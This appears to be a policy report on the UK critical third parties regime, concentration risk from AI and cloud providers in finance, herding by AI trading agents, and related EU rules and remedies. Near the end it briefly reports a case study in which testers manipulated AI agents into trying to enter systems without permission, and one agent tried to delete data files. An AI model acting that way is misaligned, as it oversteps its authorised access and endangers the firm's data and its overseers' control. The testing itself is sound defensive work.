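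The Bank is helping to fill part of this gap through BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which it joined with Germany's central bank. The project will compare rules-based asset managers with ones that use language models to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike, including under stress. BIS launched it in June and has not published any results, which would in any case come from another simulation.

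### What would have to change

The argument's main weakness for now is that few firms let AI trade by itself, as the Bank of England noted in July. Breeden warned in June that this could change quickly.

Human approval is only a partial safeguard. If fifty fund managers read nearly identical AI summaries of the same news, they may all decide to sell without any machine placing an order. People would slow the selling down and some would disagree, which could be enough to stop it. The risk should grow as firms give their models more influence over what to buy and how much, even if a person still approves each trade.

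Firms also use models in different ways. A pension fund that invests for thirty years may buy the shares that a hedge fund has to sell by Friday. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the effects of AI depend less on a model's ability than on how firms build it into their work, including the data and discretion they give it. Hansen and Lee's results support this. Telling their agents to act as professional traders cut the share of decisions that followed the private signal from 97% to 67%, and telling them to act as automated advisers cut it to 54%. But trading firms will all tell their agents to seek a profit, and that was the instruction that made Hansen and Lee's agents herd.

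A market-wide sell-off would become a serious risk only if firms that rely on similar models controlled enough money to move prices. In the example of the fifty funds, ten were too few. Those firms would also need to use borrowed money or strict loss limits, and trade in a market where few others were ready to buy. Hedge funds already borrow heavily in some markets, including those for government bonds, so borrowing would not need to increase much.

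The slow form could happen without autonomous agents, because a credit score can decide who gets a loan even when a person signs every form. In April 2025 the Bank described AI in credit risk management as still in its infancy, but said that insurers already used AI models widely for pricing and underwriting. A shared error could therefore do damage in insurance sooner than in lending. The damage would depend on how many insurers had bought the same component or data, and on whether their claims records were good enough to reveal the error before it affected several years of policies.

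## The UK's critical third parties regime

Until July 2026, UK financial regulators could tell a bank to prepare for the failure of its cloud provider, but they did not directly oversee the provider. Under the critical third parties regime, they now directly oversee a small number of suppliers. A critical third party (CTP) is a company designated by the Treasury because a failure of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee those services together. Their rules are mainly about outages and cyber-attacks, so they address the failure of a shared provider more than the risk of firms acting alike.

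### From the FPC's concern to the rules

The FPC began watching financial firms' reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and paid particular attention to cloud providers from 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud providers could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers' resilience more directly.

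Banks already had to manage their own suppliers. Cloud contracts often divide responsibility for keeping a service safe between the provider and the customer, but the regulators' joint guidance, published as the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), points out that this arrangement ignores the combined effect of a failure on many customers. If a cloud provider's failure disrupts twenty banks at once, each contract deals only with one bank's losses, and nobody has agreed to prevent the harm caused by all twenty being disrupted together.

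The government announced its plan for a new regime in 2022, and Parliament passed the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023*, which added a chapter on CTPs to the main law on UK financial regulation. The regulators published draft rules that December and received 62 responses. According to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), technology suppliers wanted the regulators to rely on suppliers' existing certificates and tests, while financial firms wanted more information from their suppliers and more accountability.

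The suppliers won some concessions. The final rules require them to rehearse their incident response with customers every two years, rather than every year as the draft proposed. The regulators also limited most of their general rules of conduct to the services that matter most to the financial system.

The final rules came out in November 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025. They applied to no companies for the next eighteen months because the Treasury had not designated any critical third parties.

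### The test for designation

Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury can consider the services separately or together. It must take into account how much the services matter to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and the number and type of firms that use them.

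The Treasury doesn't have to think a failure is likely, so a provider with an excellent record can still meet the test if one failure could do enough damage. Designation is therefore not a criticism of a company, and the rules also forbid a CTP to advertise it as an endorsement. Because the test refers to confidence, an outage that frightened savers into withdrawing their money could qualify even if every delayed payment eventually arrived.

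The regulators usually recommend companies to the Treasury for designation. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) describes how they look first at concentration, then at how a supplier's services could create or spread risks, and finally at anything else that might make a failure worse. They measure concentration by the importance of the customers as well as their number. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so the Treasury could designate a company that supplies only one bank, like vendor F in the earlier example, if that bank were important enough.

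If the Treasury sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury must consider the response and consult the regulators, and it generally aims to decide within another three months. It then makes regulations that name the company. The regulations are public, but neither House of Parliament debates or approves them. The Treasury can also start the process without a recommendation.

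The regulations name the companies but not their services. The Treasury tells each company by letter which services it considers important enough for the stricter rules, and the regulators review that list from time to time.

Removal works in much the same way. The regulators periodically check whether a CTP still meets the test and can recommend that the Treasury remove the designation. The Treasury then asks the company and others for their views, though this may go faster if everyone agrees.

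### The first four

In January 2026, three months after the Amazon outage, the Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. One of its three recommendations was that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers, according to *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. By then the rules had been in force for a year, and the committee had been pressing for designations for some time. In April the Treasury replied that it expected to make its first decisions "by the end of this year".

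It acted sooner than that. The Treasury adopted the regulations on 8 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted the designation of 4 cloud service providers* (2026). It announced them two days later, and they took effect on Monday 13 July. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the four companies:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
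- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

If the Treasury took its usual six months, it received the regulators' recommendation around the time the MPs published their report. In that case, the disagreement was probably more about speed than about whether to designate the big cloud providers. AWS had already said it was preparing on the assumption that it would become a CTP.

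Each of the four providers is one company within a larger group. The regulators can still demand information from the rest of the group, and their rules apply wherever the provider does the work. A fault in Virginia would therefore come under the regime if it seriously disrupted a service that UK finance depends on.

The committee got only part of what it had asked for, as the first round of designations included no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models, but the Treasury told MPs it had chosen the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed the designations and said the government might eventually need to consider particular AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate more companies, but only a small number in total.

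Under the two-part test, it would probably be easier to show that many financial firms use an AI developer's models than that essential services depend on them. OpenAI, for example, has plenty of customers in finance. Dependence would be much easier to show if several large banks could not make payments without one developer's model.

### What a CTP must do

Each regulator has issued its own set of rules, but the three sets impose identical duties. The version in the PRA's *Critical Third Parties* begins with six fundamental rules. A CTP must:

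1. act with integrity
2. use due skill, care and diligence
3. be prudent
4. have effective systems for managing risk
5. organise its affairs responsibly
6. be open and cooperative with the regulators

The first five apply only to "systemic third party services", those whose failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The duty of openness covers everything the CTP supplies to financial firms, so that the regulators also hear about problems that start in a non-systemic service. The regime does not cover Amazon's online shop.

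Eight more detailed requirements also apply to the systemic services.

| Requirement | What the CTP must do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give the regulators a named contact and make clear which staff are responsible for what |
| Risk management | Identify and monitor risks, and learn from incidents and tests |
| Supply chain | Manage risks from its own suppliers and take reasonable steps to make the essential ones cooperate |
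| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to keep its technology resilient, and test its defences regularly |
| Change management | Assess, test and approve each change before making it |
| Mapping | Record the people, suppliers and technology behind each service, and how they depend on each other |
| Incident management | Set a limit on disruption, keep a plan for incidents, and work with customers and regulators |
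| Termination | Prepare for the orderly end of a service, including the return of customers' data |

Some of these requirements would have been useful in the incidents described earlier. The requirement to test changes addresses the kind of mistake CrowdStrike made, and the regulators considered the resulting outage when they finished the rules, though CrowdStrike is not one of the four CTPs. The guidance lists domain name systems (DNS) among the things a provider might include in its map. A DNS fault took down much of AWS eleven months after the regulators published that list. AWS's engineers presumably already knew that many services relied on DynamoDB, so the regulators might have learned more from a map than the engineers would have.

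The termination requirement covers services that end for legal or political reasons. A designated cloud provider therefore needs a plan for orders like the US one that cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. The plan could help customers recover their data and move elsewhere, but it could not give them more notice than the government gave the provider.

The supply chain requirement could affect some AI developers indirectly. If a cloud provider's systemic service could not run without another company's model, the cloud provider would have to take reasonable steps to ensure the developer cooperated and gave the regulators relevant information. The developer would not become a CTP, and the regulators could enforce the rules only against the cloud provider.

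AI can also cause a disruption without going offline, because the rules count a service as disrupted if it does not work as intended. The guidance gives the example of an AI model that a CTP supplies to several firms and that begins to perform badly as the data changes. If a fraud model gave every bank the wrong scores, that might therefore be a reportable incident, provided that the model was part of a systemic service and the disruption was serious.

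### When the duties begin

The general rules and the duty to report incidents apply from the day a designation takes effect, but a CTP has longer to produce the documents and carry out the tests. The dates for the four cloud providers are as follows.

| Duty | First due | How often after that |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | 13 July 2026 | Whenever one occurs |
| Assess its own compliance | Mid-October 2026 | Every year |
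| Map its systemic services | Mid-July 2027 | Update at least once a year |
| Write a plan for incidents | Mid-July 2027 | Assess regularly |
| Rehearse the plan with customers | Mid-July 2027 | At least every two years |
| Test severe scenarios | Mid-July 2027 | At least once a year |

The deadline for scenario tests comes from the guidance. The rules themselves require only regular testing.

The first self-assessment is meant to show the regulators where a provider falls short, so they know what to look at first. The guidance warns providers against an excessive "good news culture". Only the regulators receive this first self-assessment. Customers get the results of the required tests and the later annual self-assessments, from which the provider can remove sensitive details.

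In a scenario test, the provider must assume that something has already gone wrong, such as a malicious employee deleting data or a major update failing, and work out whether it could restore the service in time. The guidance suggests making a scenario harder by setting it on a public holiday or during peak demand. The provider chooses the scenarios, but the regulators can ask for others.

"In time" means within a limit the provider sets for itself, known in the rules as the maximum tolerable level of disruption. This limit should include at least one measure of time, and the provider must tell its customers what the limit is. The regulators had proposed that providers take account of the limits banks set for their own services, but they dropped this after the consultation. Under the guidance, a provider should now encourage its customers to say how quickly they would need a service back.

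### Powers to direct, investigate and punish

A regulator can direct a CTP to do or stop doing something if this would help the regulator meet its legal objectives. The regulator must give its reasons in writing, and the CTP can object or go to a tribunal. In an emergency, the direction can take effect immediately. The regulators must normally consult one another before using their powers, which should reduce the risk of conflicting directions.

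The Act generally protects a cloud provider from paying damages if it follows a regulator's direction in good faith and the regulator gave the direction to reduce a threat to the financial system. This protection could apply if, for example, a regulator directed a provider to restore banks' payment systems before those of its other customers, and some of the customers who had to wait sued.

The regulators can demand information and documents, order a review by an independent expert, and appoint investigators if they suspect that a CTP has broken the rules. They can also seek a warrant to enter premises, but a British warrant would not let them enter a data centre abroad, such as one in Virginia.

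The regulators' powers to punish are narrower. The Act's chapter on CTPs gives them no power to fine a provider. A regulator can publish a statement that a provider has broken the rules. It can also stop the provider from supplying financial firms, stop the firms from using the provider, or attach conditions to a service.

However, the regulator must first be satisfied that the restriction would not threaten financial stability or confidence. The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could pose that threat, so the regulator almost certainly could not ban all of them immediately. It could more realistically ban new contracts or restrict one service. Public criticism may worry a cloud provider more than the legal form of that criticism suggests, because reliability is a large part of what the provider sells.

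The Act normally lets some people claim damages when a company breaks the regulators' rules, but it excludes such claims under this regime. A bank that lost money because a provider broke the rules would generally have to rely on its contract with the provider.

### How a serious outage would unfold

The earlier example shows how the rules would work. A cloud failure at 9am stops banks A and B from paying bank C by noon. Suppose the cloud provider became a CTP two years ago.

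Before the outage, the provider has mapped the service that A and B use and found that it depends on a login system in another country. It has tested what would happen if that system failed and set a maximum disruption of four hours. A and B have received the test results and know the limit. The provider has also rehearsed its incident plan with a sample of customers, including A but not B. B did not have to take part, although the guidance says that doing so is in a bank's own interest.

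Bank A should have noticed by now that it could miss its payment to C even if the provider meets its own target. The payment is due by noon, but an outage that starts at 9am could last until 1pm without exceeding the provider's limit.

Once the service fails, the provider must send a first report to the regulators and the affected customers "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed deadline in hours. The report describes what has failed and where, the cause if known, the provider's response and how long it expects repairs to take. The regulators also receive the names of the affected firms, a list no single bank could compile, and can use it to see who else might soon be short of cash.

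The provider has some discretion at this stage because it must report only serious disruption. Disruption that lasts beyond its four-hour limit should count as serious, but the first report shouldn't wait that long. The guidance therefore tells the provider to consider its own response too. If it has already called in senior managers and specialist teams, the incident is probably serious enough to report. If gathering details would delay the report, the provider should send it quickly and add them later.

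At 10.30am the engineers find the cause, and at 1pm the outage passes the four-hour limit. Each is a significant change, so the provider has to send an update. It would also have to send one if, for example, criminals began sending customers malware disguised as a fix. To reach many firms at once, it can use a group such as the sector response framework run by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group.

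Bank C uses a different cloud but is still short of cash. The rules count a firm as affected if the incident may seriously harm its finances, so C arguably qualifies. But the provider may not know that A and B owe C money, and C will probably hear about the outage from those banks or from the regulators.

When the service returns at 3pm, the provider reports this too. The regulators normally expect a final report within 30 working days. It must explain the root cause as far as the provider knows it, how likely the failure is to happen again, and what the provider will change and by when. It should also suggest anything its customers could do better. If the provider broke a rule, perhaps by installing an update without testing it, the regulators will consider how promptly it told them and fixed the problem when deciding what action to take.

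None of this gets the money to C by noon. A and B remain responsible for their own payments, and the regime does not change their duties. They should have checked the provider before signing the contract, as they would any other supplier, and planned for an outage and for leaving the provider. During the outage, A has to decide by mid-morning whether to switch to a backup, and what to tell C and its own customers.

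A may also have to report to the PRA. Firms must already notify it of certain incidents, according to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), and new rules on reporting incidents and suppliers come into force on 18 March 2027. HSF Kramer expects the supplier reports to help the regulators find future candidates for designation. If A had no other way of paying C, A's directors will be accountable for that, even if the cloud provider followed the rules.

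## What the regime leaves out and what else could be done

The critical third parties regime can make a cloud provider more reliable and give regulators more information about it. If the regime's tests and maps halved the downtime of the shared provider in the earlier example, from 0.1% to 0.05%, the chance that all twenty firms are down at a given moment would also halve, to 1 in 2,000. That would be worthwhile, but all twenty firms would still rely on one company. The rules don't limit how many banks a provider can serve, and they don't create a competitor for the banks to move to.

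The rules do even less about firms acting alike. A designated provider must report serious disruptions, including when a service does not work as intended. If fifty funds ask a model about the same news and all get the same sensible answer, the service has worked as intended, so the provider does not have to report it.

### Whether to designate an AI developer

None of the four designated companies is a specialist AI developer, and how far their duties extend to such a developer depends on how a bank buys the model. A bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud gets the model and the servers from one corporate group, so the regulators can ask a single CTP about both. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through AWS, AWS has to manage the risk that Anthropic fails as its supplier, but Anthropic itself has no duties to the regulators under the regime. If the bank buys Claude directly from Anthropic,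 the regime might cover the servers Claude runs on but not Anthropic's own work.

Even at a designated cloud provider, the stricter duties cover only systemic services, and outsiders cannot tell whether those include AI models. Cloud providers also cannot make some decisions for an AI developer, such as when to retire a model and what to change in an update.

The Treasury Committee has pushed hardest to bring AI developers into the regime, and wanted this done by the end of 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, quotes Hillier in April as "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a set of recommendations to government, regulators and industry, came out the day after the four designations took effect. It describes several large AI models as "becoming systemically critical"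 to financial firms while remaining outside direct oversight. But it recommends only that the authorities assess the key AI and cloud providers and designate them "where appropriate", which is milder than what the MPs wanted.

The process is slow, which is a good argument for starting early. If the regulators recommended a developer in January 2027, the usual timetable would give them its first map in about July 2028. By Bailey's estimate of how long a model lasts, something more powerful would have replaced the developer's best model six to nine times by then. Such frequent replacement is also a reason to doubt how useful the map would be, unless the developer updated it far more often than the yearly minimum.

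The Bank of England's position is more conditional. In her April letter to the committee, Breeden wrote that an AI provider could become a CTP if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The Bank saw no systemic risk in firms' use of advanced AI at that point, so the legal case for designation was fairly weak. It is probably stronger now, but highly material systems are still a small share of the AI that firms use.

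Designating an AI developer would also take up scarce expertise, because the regulators would need people who understand how it trains and updates its models. For now, those people might do more good examining a little-known payments software company.

Neither the Bank nor the Treasury has ruled out designating a developer, and in April the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby would not reveal which firms were under consideration. Waiting seems defensible as long as the regulators use the time to find out which payments, fraud checks and security work depend on which developer, and the new supplier reports should help with that. Meanwhile, UK Finance (2026) points out that the Bank expects other important technology providers to be resilient, whether or not they are CTPs. But the regulators have to pursue this mainly through the banks that buy from those providers.

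### The European Union's longer list

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect in January 2025, the same month as the UK rules. In November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, named 19 critical technology providers. Their list included companies from all four groups that the UK later designated, as well as IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and the data centre owner Equinix. Like the UK list, it included no specialist AI developer.

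| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation | The European supervisory authorities |
| First designations | Four companies, July 2026 | 19 companies, November 2025 |
| Telling a provider to change | Regulators can give binding directions | Overseers make recommendations, and the provider must follow them or explain why not |
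| Fines | None | Daily penalties for withholding information or obstructing an inspection |
| Last resort | Regulators can restrict or stop the provider's services to financial firms | National authorities can make financial firms suspend or stop using a service |

The EU's daily penalty can reach 1% of a provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion of annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months. This gives a provider good reason to answer the overseers' questions, but they cannot impose the penalty just because a data centre failed.

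*UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, describes the UK's approach to designation as more flexible than the EU's. The UK's deadlines are indicative, and companies get more time to make their case. This flexibility may partly explain why the UK's first designations came eight months after the EU's.

DORA also deals with concentration more directly. Before signing a contract for an important function, a financial firm must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends heavily on that provider or its close partners. This should discourage a bank from relying on one supplier for everything. It would not stop the ten banks in the earlier example from all ending up on cloud Z, because each bank assesses only its own contracts.

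### Firms' own exit plans

In both the UK and the EU, a bank is still responsible for coping when its supplier fails. The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, spent much of 2026 describing how to prepare well for AI. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists 12 practices, the last of which covers outside suppliers.

The FSB's draft describes firms keeping a record of their AI suppliers and the companies behind them. Firms might ask a provider how it has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of chips or energy. Their contracts should give them rights to information, audits and an orderly end to the service. If a supplier won't provide enough information, a firm can do more testing itself, restrict the product to low-risk work or decide not to use it. The draft also describes large banks reading vendors' release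 notes to catch new AI features they haven't approved.

A firm should have an exit plan for its most important uses of AI, which could be to switch to another provider or go back to manual work. Going back to manual work can be hard. Suppose a bank's fraud model checks a million payments a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. Someone working an eight-hour day can check 160, so the bank would need 6,250 people to replace the model. If it checked only large payments to new recipients, and these were 0.2% of the total, it would need 13. Before the model fails, the bank has to choose that rule, train those people and decide to accept the extra fraud.

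Wraight reports that 54% of respondents to the October survey had trouble applying their model risk rules to models bought from vendors. The FSB admits that the documents developers publish about their models are generally not written for finance. They may describe what a model can do without explaining how a bank could safely connect it to its own systems.

The practices are voluntary. When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier AI, although some would help. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, still has 12 practices and adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one of its case studies, testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without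 permission. One agent tried to delete data files. A firm with an agent like this needs a quick way to switch it off as well as a plan for replacing it.

All this mainly addresses the risk that a supplier fails or withdraws. None of the 12 headline practices involves checking whether a firm's models make the same decisions as its rivals' models, which a firm could hardly do alone.

### Second providers and fallback models

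An instant switch to a second provider is usually easier to arrange for an AI model than for a whole payment system, because a fraud model, for example, does not keep the official record of who has paid whom. A bank could run 5% of its payments through both models every day and compare the scores, so that it already knows what the second model's scores mean when the first model fails. If the two models cost the same, this adds about 5% to the bank's model fees, plus the wages of staff who keep the second model's cut-offs up to date.

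The second model should come from another developer and run on another cloud. An open-weight model on the bank's own computers would also protect it against a government order like the one that cut off Fable 5, though the results might be worse.

A second model can also act as a check on the first, so this measure does something about shared mistakes as well as outages. How much it does depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gives the wrong yes-or-no answer in 10% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of cases, so the second model disagrees with nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the share of cases in which both are wrong is:

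0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

The second model now catches fewer than half of the first one's mistakes. The models disagree in 9% of all cases, and staff would have to review all of these disagreements to find the 4.5% of cases in which the first model was wrong. Since more accurate models tend to share more errors, buying the two best ones may not provide much of a check.

If every bank tests its main model against the same second model, the system gains even less. The regulators could ask large firms which fallback they have chosen, which would be an easy way to find out whether they all expect to use the same one on the same day.

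### The Bank of England's tests

The Treasury Committee also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI. In her April reply, Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, and described several kinds of test.

One is an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets, which will help the Bank design its wider stress tests. It is mostly about AI companies as investments and less about shared suppliers.

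The Bank was also working to add AI scenarios to its tests of cyber and operational resilience, which address the first route. UK Finance names two of the tests under consideration, CBEST and STAR-FS, in which hired specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into a firm's systems. A group test could be more useful for finding common dependencies. Twenty banks rehearsing the same outage together might discover that they all planned to call the same repair company. Firms can start with two scenarios published by the AI taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which attackers use new AI technology.

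These tests take up the time of staff who would otherwise be fixing systems, and a test attack on live systems can go wrong. The FSB thought in June that the ethical, legal and practical problems of using AI scenarios and tools in such attacks needed more work. A test also only finds weaknesses, and somebody then has to pay to remove them.

For the second route, the Bank is working with other authorities on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse. Breeden wrote that the work could also explore how the agents' goals should take account of public policy. If a trading agent's scoring included a small penalty for selling into a falling market, it would sell more slowly, which would help everyone else. But its owner would get worse prices than rivals whose agents sold at once, so few firms would volunteer. Regulators would probably have to impose the penalty on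 every large trading firm and check that none had removed it. That would be a demanding rule to base on evidence from a simulated market, but Hansen and Lee's experiment at least suggests that changing an agent's instructions can change how it trades.

### Sharing incidents

Under the current rules, regulators hear about serious incidents, but banks may never hear about each other's small mistakes. The AI adoption plan recommends a voluntary database of AI incidents and near misses that would not identify the firms involved and might be run with CMORG's support.

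This could help with both routes, especially with the slow kind of shared mistake. If the ten lenders whose credit models all leave out the same kind of debt each have an independent 10% chance of noticing the error in a given year, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With sharing, all ten could hear about it, whereas nine might otherwise keep lending at the wrong price.

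The report would need to name the model or component and its version, even if it left out the bank's name. Otherwise the other nine lenders would not know it applied to them. Vendors may object, and a list of unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers, so access would have to be limited. Firms in a voluntary scheme would also have a reason to read other firms' reports without writing any. The plan gives the idea only medium priority, which seems too low given how little it would cost.

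### Slowing a sell-off

Trading limits and halts address fast correlated selling, whatever caused it. UK rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to limit their orders and to be able to cancel all of them at once. The rules also require exchanges to be able to halt trading when prices move sharply.

A halt is most useful if the sellers have made a mistake. If a false story has reached every firm's model, fifteen minutes may be enough for someone to deny it. But if the sellers need cash, a halt could make things worse, because their margin calls are still due and they cannot sell anything to pay them.

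The prospect of a halt can also make people rush to act before it happens. In January 2016 China introduced a rule under which a 5% fall in the market paused share trading for fifteen minutes and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On the rule's fourth day the market closed about half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt stopped them.

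Trading halts would also do little for gilts, which investors mostly trade directly with dealers, so a stock exchange could not have stopped the 2022 crisis. In March 2023 the FPC instead recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of around 2.5 percentage points.

Limiting borrowing in this way can work even when every model gives the same recommendation. In the earlier example, each of the fifty funds had £100 million of its own money and £300 million of borrowed money. If a rule limited borrowing to £100 million, each fund would hold £200 million of shares, and the first 1% fall would cost it £2 million. All fifty funds would again follow their models and sell 5% of their shares, but these sales would total only £500 million and lower the price by another 0.5%. Each fund would then have lost about £3 million, or 3% of its capital, well below the 7% loss that would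 force it to sell more.

The limit would make funds buy less and earn less in good years, and might leave markets with fewer buyers. But a regulator could justify it without knowing anything about the funds' AI, which is a big advantage while nobody can measure how similar firms' models are. None of this helps with shared errors in lending or insurance, where there is no trading to slow down.

### Competition and supplier choice

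Competition measures are meant to make the cloud market less concentrated, or at least make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held almost two thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, according to figures cited by the House of Lords Library. The only non-American companies in the top eight were Chinese.

In July 2025 an inquiry by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year. It recommended that the authority consider using its new digital markets powers on Amazon and Microsoft. Regulators with such powers can target fees for moving data out, technical differences that make software hard to move, and licences that make Microsoft's software more expensive on rival clouds. The EU's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027.

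Lower fees for moving data help with the first route, but slowly, because a bank that switches providers still has to rebuild and retest its payment system, which costs far more. Easier switching might not even reduce concentration, because some banks would move to the largest provider, though they would at least be able to leave again. Competition in cloud computing does almost nothing about models that produce similar outputs.

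The technology industry mostly prefers supplier choice to heavier regulation. techUK's paper on control and supplier choice, *AI and the Sovereignty Dividend*, came out on 25 November 2026. MLex's *Define digital sovereignty around control, UK industry group says* (2026) summarises a September report in which techUK asked the government to use its purchasing rules to encourage systems that work together. techUK also wanted regulators to have more technical skill.

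According to Business Quarter, the recommendations around the November paper include more consistent checks on suppliers and contract terms that cover the withdrawal of an AI model. A term could require a developer to give six months' notice before retiring a model, giving a bank time to test a replacement. Notice terms would not help against a sudden government order like the one for Fable 5. The recommendations also include designing systems so that a firm can change one supplier without replacing everything, which is sensible but makes them more expensive to build.

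Beyond better contracts, the adoption plan recommends that the government consider making it easier to switch providers, and that it help financial firms work with young British AI companies. Those companies may take years to become realistic alternatives for a large bank, and some will fail, so relying on them is also risky.

techUK represents technology suppliers, which have an obvious interest in lighter checks, but its complaint about duplication has some force. Suppose each bank's checks cost a supplier £20,000. With twenty bank customers, that comes to £400,000. Microsoft would not notice, but a start-up with £2 million of revenue would spend a fifth of it on questionnaires. Heavier duties can therefore protect the largest suppliers from competition, and make concentration worse.

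The adoption plan proposes a voluntary scheme in which an independent assessor checks an AI provider once for everyone. If that check cost £100,000, the start-up's bill would fall to 5% of its revenue. Each bank would still have to decide whether the model suited its own use. But if all twenty banks relied on the same certificate, they would all miss any flaw the assessor had missed. The scheme would need more than one assessor, and large banks should probably keep doing some tests of their own.

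The CTP regime mostly avoids this problem because it puts duties on a few very large companies, not their small competitors. Designating AI developers could put specialist firms at a disadvantage. Google already has staff preparing maps and tests for its cloud business who could also cover its models, while a specialist developer would have to build such a team from scratch.
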